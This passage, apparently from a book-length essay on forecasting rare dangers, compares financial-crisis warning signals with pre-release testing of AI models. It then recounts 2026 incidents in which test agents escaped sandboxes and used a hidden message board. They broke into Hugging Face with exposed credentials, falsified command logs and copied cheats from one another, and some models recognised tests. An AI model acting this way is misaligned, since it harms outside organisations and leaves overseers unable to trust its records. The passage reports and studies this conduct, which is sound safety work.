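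Kohn correctly noted that Japan had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial economy in the previous fifteen years while relying on the traditional banks that Rajan considered safer. He also accepted that people might overestimate how stable the economy was. Rajan's account of how a crisis would happen is more impressive than his forecast. He called the probability of a meltdown small and gave no date, so the crisis by itself does not show that his estimate was better than Kohn's.

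Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had given a related warning at the same annual meeting in 2003. They argued that success against inflation could let excessive borrowing go further than before. Central banks raise interest rates when inflation rises, so if a credit boom did not cause inflation, they would see no reason to act until it collapsed. Borio and White wanted central banks to respond to rapid growth in credit and asset prices even when inflation was low. Greenspan thought a central bank could not reliably identify a bubble before it burst and would do better to limit the damage afterwards.

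The BIS economists also had data to support their theory. In 2002 Borio and Philip Lowe had found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices came before banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. Still, anyone who acted on the 2003 warning would have seemed wrong for about four years.

### Risks that nobody pictures

In Rajan's account, managers know about the tail risk and hide it. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offered a different explanation in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In their model, neither investors nor banks consider unlikely bad outcomes.

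Suppose a pool of mortgages will be worth 100 in good times, 90 in a mild downturn and 60 in a housing crash. Investors want something completely safe. If nobody thinks of the crash, the lowest value anyone considers is 90, so a bank can sell claims worth 90 as safe, although only 60 of that is. The better banks become at dividing up such pools, the more of these seemingly safe claims they can sell.

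The trouble begins when bad news makes people think of the crash, even if it hasn't happened and isn't likely. Investors who wanted complete safety discover that they don't have it, and they all try to sell to a small number of buyers. Banks that hold the same claims with borrowed money make the fall in prices worse, but in the model, markets are fragile even without much borrowing.

The theory describes behavior like that in the button experiments, where people who had not seen a rare loss acted as if it could not occur. It also suggests a different remedy from Rajan's. He proposed that managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay invested in the funds they manage until a year after leaving, which would discourage a manager who is hiding a risk but not one who has never thought of it. A regulator would instead have to ask what these supposedly safe assets would be worth in an outcome that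 nobody in the market is discussing. The theory's weakness is that neglect of a risk is easy to identify after a crisis but hard to prove beforehand.

### Crises that were partly foreseeable

Historical evidence suggests that several of the officials who managed the 2008 crisis were too pessimistic when they later said that nobody can reliably predict one. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) studied bank lending in 14 developed countries since 1870 and found that rapid credit growth came before crises. The effect was fairly small. Credit growth one standard deviation above normal raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points.

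Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found a much stronger signal in data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 by looking for booms in credit and prices at the same time. A country enters the business "red zone" when its three-year growth in business lending relative to the economy is in the top fifth of the sample and its three-year growth in share prices is in the top third. The household red zone applies the same thresholds to household debt and house prices.

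In normal times, when neither credit nor prices are growing fast, the chance of a crisis within three years is about 7%. It is 45% in the business red zone and 37% in the household red zone. There is also a "yellow zone" with lower thresholds.

| Signal | Crises with a signal in the previous three years | Signals followed by a crisis within three years | Other years with a signal in the previous three years | Likelihood ratio |
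|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% | 11% | 3.7 |
| Household red zone | 48% | 37% | 16% | 3.1 |
| Either red zone | 64% | 36% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Both red zones | 16% | 79% | 3% | 5.5 |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 20% | 59% | 1.4 |

The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the fourth. Every threshold leads to some mistakes. A regulator who waits until both red zones apply will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss about five crises in six. A regulator who acts in either yellow zone will catch four crises in five, but 80% of the signals will be false alarms.

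When a red zone did precede a crisis, it first appeared about three to four years earlier on average. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and had been there for three years when Rajan and Kohn disagreed. Allowing for booms in other countries, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

Hindsight could explain some of this success, since the researchers chose their signal after 2008. When they applied the same thresholds to data from before 2000 alone, the business signal worked about as well and the household signal worked better. When they set each year's thresholds using only earlier data, the results were only somewhat weaker. Borio and Lowe had also found much the same pattern five years before the crisis, which is further reassurance.

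### The price of a false alarm

Since most red-zone signals are false, the case for acting on them depends on the cost of being wrong. Greenwood and colleagues assume that a crisis costs 150% of a year's output in the long run. In their example, a forceful measure, such as making banks hold much more capital, would reduce the severity of a crisis by 30% but lower output by 1% for two years if no crisis was coming. The measure would then save 45% of a year's output when the signal was right and cost 2% when it was wrong. On these figures, a government should act whenever its country enters either red zone.

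This conclusion depends on the 30% figure, and the researchers say that no rigorous estimate of it exists. They also report that economies grew at a fairly normal rate after false signals, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But this mainly shows that many booms end harmlessly. It does not measure what a government would lose by stopping a harmless boom, which may include investments that would have paid off for decades.

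Even so, this calculation is possible for financial crises, while no one can do it for most rare catastrophes. Officials who consider a signal too weak can say how costly a false alarm would have to be to justify ignoring the signal.

### Why one country's history is too short

Danielsson and colleagues note that a typical developed country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years, so a regulator may see just one in a career. Only 6% of years fall in the business red zone defined by Greenwood and colleagues. In 65 years of records, one country would have about four such years, probably next to each other. Nobody could tell from those years whether the true chance of a crisis was 10% or 45%.

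Combining data from 42 countries gives more than 1,200 yearly observations and 50 crises. The data also include booms that ended well, so researchers can calculate a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate. The accident investigations in earlier sections mostly lacked cases that ended well. Combining countries also works because economists can measure credit and prices in much the same way everywhere, countries survive their crises and keep records, and borrowing seems to cause trouble in a similar way in different places.

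The 45% figure comes from 75 country-years, but the effective sample is smaller because many of these are consecutive years of the same boom, and crises often strike many countries together. Greenwood and colleagues widen their margins of error to allow for this. Germany had a crisis in 2008 despite being far from both red zones in 2007. In 2007, about a third of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone, and a slightly larger share were in the household one.

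There is no such collection of separate histories for a danger that affects the whole world at once. The rule of three then applies to a single short record, and even the bound it gives is unreliable if calm increases the danger.

### Borrowing for AI in 2026

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warned that companies were financing AI in an "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" way. The largest cloud-computing companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued worldwide by companies with good credit ratings. This was more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

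The financing is circular because some AI companies lend to or invest in others that have promised them future business. If a borrower fails, its lender may lose both the loan and a customer. The financing is also opaque because complicated deals make it hard to see who would bear the loss. The committee concluded that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others.

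The same document contains plenty of reassuring evidence. AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November, and some hedge funds worsened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited. British banks had ample capital, and AI investment was supporting economic growth. The committee left its countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up for bad times, at its normal level of 2%. It also completed a review that will lower the capital major British banks must hold.

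Much of this evidence fits both a sound system and a fragile one:

- **The limited damage in November.** The system may be resilient, or the shock may have been too small or in the wrong place to test it. Kohn and Rajan disagreed about the share price falls of 2001 to 2003 in the same way.
- **The lower capital requirements.** Minsky's theory predicts that regulators will relax after years without a crisis. But the committee argues that stress tests show banks could cope with conditions far worse than it expects, and it warns that going much further would risk instability.
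- **The year since the previous warning.** The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already said that companies would pay for about half of AI infrastructure with outside money, mostly debt. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that this warning, too, came with a cut in capital requirements, the first since 2008. No crisis followed within the year. But even in the business red zone the chance of a crisis in the first year is only 13%, compared with about 4% in an average year. A quiet year should therefore lower a 50% belief that the danger is real to only about 47%.

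The historical signals do not settle the question either. To reach the business red zone, a country's business debt has to grow by about 9% of its yearly output in three years. The cloud companies' bonds for 2026 equal roughly 1% of American output, so three years at that pace would add only about 3%, a third of the required growth, even if none of the money replaced old debt. But other AI companies are also borrowing, and a measure of total debt cannot show whether the losses would fall on a few fragile lenders. Share prices have also swung widely, so this is not the kind of calm that Danielsson and colleagues studied.

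A large AI borrower's default would be much better evidence. The committee's fear would look exaggerated if the lenders known to hold the debt absorbed the loss, and justified if large losses appeared at institutions that nobody knew were exposed. In the second case, the crisis might already have begun. Regulators could learn some of this sooner by requiring lenders to report what they have lent to AI companies, directly and through funds.

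## What tests of AI models show before release

Developers can test an AI model for dangerous behaviour before anyone outside the company uses it, but tests can miss failures that developers learn about only once people use the model. A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Forecasting the worst query

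Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge the difference in scale. Many of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They started from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. They call the chance that a query draws out a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and their method uses the highest of these probabilities to predict still higher ones:

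1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query. Researchers can sample many answers, or calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
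5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. Converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The line therefore forecasts a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A test that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

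Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than the ten highest.

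This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear, but not to estimate how often. Most of the checks also measured only the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller check with freely sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

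The method assumes that the queries after release differ from those in the sample only in number. But attackers can change their approach, and people find new uses for a more capable model. The straight line is also an assumption, and the theorem on the missing mass makes some assumption of this kind necessary. If a behaviour depends on a trigger unlike any of the sampled queries, the ten highest scores contain no information about it.

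### Counting what almost never happens

In an earlier, narrower study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model would choose one particular word as its most likely next word. In one method, they searched for inputs that produce the word, then corrected for having searched. In another, they used the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word. They split each input's numbers into a part that favours the word and a remainder, then combined parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations.

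Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that both strategies have trouble with the rarest outputs. The search often finds no example, so its estimate is zero. Recombination usually overestimates the chance because it treats the parts as independent when they are not. Parulekar and Liu instead divide a rare event into stages, so that a chance of 1 in a million becomes, for example, six steps with a chance of 1 in 10 each. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When missing a danger counted much more than raising a false alarm, recombination did better because it overestimated.

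Newer work applies similar ideas to whole answers from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose its most likely words. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

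To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each one, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

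Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 12 models, the estimated chance of an extreme waste of computing resources similarly depended heavily on which prompts the researchers assumed. Better sampling makes such estimates more precise, but it doesn't show which queries people will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an attempt to make forecasting easier by training agents so that a small set of tasks is a better guide to their worst failures.

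### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make test queries more realistic by taking them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a new one. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

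The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For banned content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to remove. But overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.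 A method like this is most valuable when a new model differs a lot from the old one, but that is also when old conversations are the poorest guide to new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It distorts a test only if the model also acts on it, for example by following rules it would otherwise break. The first well-known sign, a fairly harmless one, came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus found an odd sentence in a long document and suggested that someone had put it there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention.

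By October 2025, Anthropic had decided not to publish full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Many standard tests are even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, it labelled as tests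 at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use.

Companies report the latest figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was much more likely than earlier ones to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

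OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples of Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. These percentages include only explicit statements, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

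### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and always if it does. If r is the chance that it recognises the test, a pass has a likelihood ratio, for danger against safety, of

r + 0.2 × (1 − r)

| Chance of recognising the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
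|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.992 | 9.9% |

In the last row, the test is almost worthless. Repeating it may not help, because a model that recognises one blackmail scenario will probably recognise its variants. The example deliberately assumes an extreme case, in which a dangerous model always behaves well once it recognises a test. Anthropic's finding of modest effects suggests that current models are not like that.

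A test that OpenAI's Astra model passed shows how hard it is to judge what a pass means. After agents in an earlier test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that combines a very hard or impossible hacking task with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs and so probably recognised the test. This objection probably overstates the problem, because OpenAI reports that the reasoning was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose, which is different from noticing that the tempting target is a trap.

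Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real but incomplete. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 serious violations by Astra, such as using a secret key without permission, compared with 73 by Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer violations when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. But the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with what looked like accidental internet access. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

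A failed test can also be less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra often considered that the institute's challenges might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognized that the challenges were simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the results.

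### Cheating that spreads

All these methods test one model at a time, but agents increasingly work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test or report that the task was impossible. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

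Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs and see whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In an experiment with an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Even when the reviewer rejected a cheat, the record showed agents a method that worked on the faulty test.

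The cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat, and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents did not get cheating neighbours at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

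The most striking figures all come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can find cheats on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to redefine symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick.

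A low rate of cheating in single agents therefore gives little assurance about a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. Once a faulty check accepts that cheat, most of the team may copy it. In Vaid's teams, an initial cheat was even more likely, because 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

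Some behaviour may appear only in groups of agents. In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently found one another on a hidden message board and divided up the work, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports. Developers can test groups before release, but they must choose the group's size, tools and means of communication, and each choice can change the result.

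### What tests find early and what needs scale

Tests are most useful for behaviour that is fairly common, that a single model shows by itself, and that someone has thought to look for or would notice in a transcript. An automated review of replayed conversations would have found the browser trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. Tests can also check for dangers that nobody would want to discover through use, such as a model explaining how to make a chemical weapon.

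Tests before release are less likely to catch very rare failures. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once a model is widely used. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a billion real conversations would produce about 100 cases. Even if the simulation contains no failures of any kind, the overall failure rate could still be 3 in a million under the rule of three, which would mean 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

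More realistic tests can narrow this gap, but Williams and colleagues point out that an agent with access to live systems could cause, during the test, the damage that the test is meant to predict. There is already evidence of this risk. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

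Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, when the queries are real. If the highest probabilities climb towards a dangerous level, developers can forecast how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. This would warn them before the first serious failure, but only for behaviours they had already decided to measure. It would give little warning of a cheat that spreads through a group of agents within a few rounds.

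## The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The break-in is the best case so far for judging whether waiting reveals an AI danger in time, because OpenAI had seen several smaller signs in the weeks before and later published a dated account of them.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied on sandboxes instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but all could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

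### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one agent left a note on the shared service asking for a missing file. Others found it and began leaving notes too. | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | Around this time, one team noticed an agent using the notes and going online. |
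| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. | Responders traced a monitoring alert to the test. On-call staff advised that it need not be stopped. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use knocked out the service. | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July | Agents got online by a new route, started a new message board and found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. | No response reported |
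| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | No response reported |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. | An alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face. |

The on-call staff had a reasonable defence on 27 June, because agents told to hack will set off security alarms whether or not anything is wrong. An alarm during a hacking test therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the responders had also found that the agents were using the service as a message board. This was much stronger evidence that something was wrong, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and a properly working test should never produce messages between them.

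After the outage, responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. They responded much as a company would to a human intruder, by finding the security hole and closing it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

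Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, and it reported the attack to the police and other authorities as it would any other crime. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe.

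On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. For a week, Hugging Face had known about the break-in but not who was behind it, while OpenAI, which had the agents responsible on its own machines, had not known about it at all. Barry Turner found the same division of knowledge in many of the accident reports he studied.

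### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

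Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the prescribed way. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

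The agents were fairly well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. In Vaid's experiments, a similar share of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

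In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had falsified entries to show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials of the technique. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned fooling the automated scorer, never people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

Wijk and colleagues are frank about the limits of their work:

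- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not study the notes in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI responded. They also did not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- **Access.** They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, although they say that, except where they note it, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
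- **Reading.** They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. This model had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators checked their coverage by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimate that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. Only OpenAI has described what its staff knew in May and June and what they did about it, and these are the most important facts for judging whether waiting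 works.

### Where the warning was lost

Waiting for evidence helps only if a danger produces smaller warning signs, people notice them and interpret them correctly, they still have the time and will to act, and the lessons still apply to the next system.

This case supports the view that AI dangers appear first in small ways. Before July, agents had passed notes, gone online without permission and taken over the shared service. On 13 May, one had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. OpenAI saw several of these signs and had enough time to act on them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and pausing a test is much less disruptive than grounding a fleet of aircraft.

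The failure came when people had to understand the warning signs and pass that understanding on. The warnings from Davis-Besse would have had to pass between organisations to reach Three Mile Island, but at OpenAI the information did not get through even within one company.

OpenAI's lessons from the outage also went out of date almost at once, because its repairs blocked the old routes and the agents found another. OpenAI had been training the internal model while the earlier message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. When it later examined one of the training runs behind this model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards by doing so. A model can learn from its own near misses before its developers do, so the early episodes were signs of the danger and probably also one of its causes.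 By contrast, a valve that sticks in Ohio does not make a valve in Pennsylvania more likely to stick.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also says that its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the people who built the system knew what had happened, and a monitor usually does better on the incident that inspired it than on the next one. The new default may be the more useful change because staff do not have to understand an alert before acting on it.

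The incident ended partly by luck. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private collections of code. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Some agents had also stopped searching after finding nothing about the scorer, which suggests their aims were narrow. The shutdown was not a deliberate response by OpenAI, so the limited damage is weak evidence about its safeguards at the time.

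### A cheat or a last warning

Experts disagree about what the incident means. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who thinks the agents cheated to do what OpenAI had asked and denies that they ran amok. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that other critics blame many of the year's incidents on poor security at the companies.

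OpenAI's data give this view some support. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. These findings suggest that developers can prevent much of this behaviour by removing impossible tasks and giving clearer instructions.

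But the agents did not quite follow their instructions, which told them to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he does not use it to imply that the model had malicious goals. This seems the most accurate description, since a system can do serious damage while only trying to get a better test score.

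Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic, though she says this is her own view and not METR's. Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating mostly involved single agents that changed a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and experimented with hiding what they did. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, from which they could influence later models. At the end of August, she expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. She considers the incident a major warning shot and fears there may not be another one as clear, because later agents could hide their tracks and companies could play down what they find.

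Cotra also puts the incident more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover. This estimate is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure that distance. The argument about hiding is stronger. These agents made little effort to deceive human reviewers, and OpenAI reports that the agents wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because of this openness, and they cannot count on it next time.

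If Woodward is right, companies that repair their sandboxes and see no further break-ins have good reason to feel safer. But if agents learn to hide their misbehavior, as Cotra fears, a year without detected break-ins should not reassure anyone, because it would look much the same whether or not agents were misbehaving. Better evidence would come from repeating the test with solvable tasks and no route to the internet, and from looking for falsified records that could only have been meant for human readers.

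### Companies begin to look

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. It went through 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

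Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models reached the internet without breaking out of anything. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. It had considered that the attack might be real but persuaded itself otherwise, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model attacked a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

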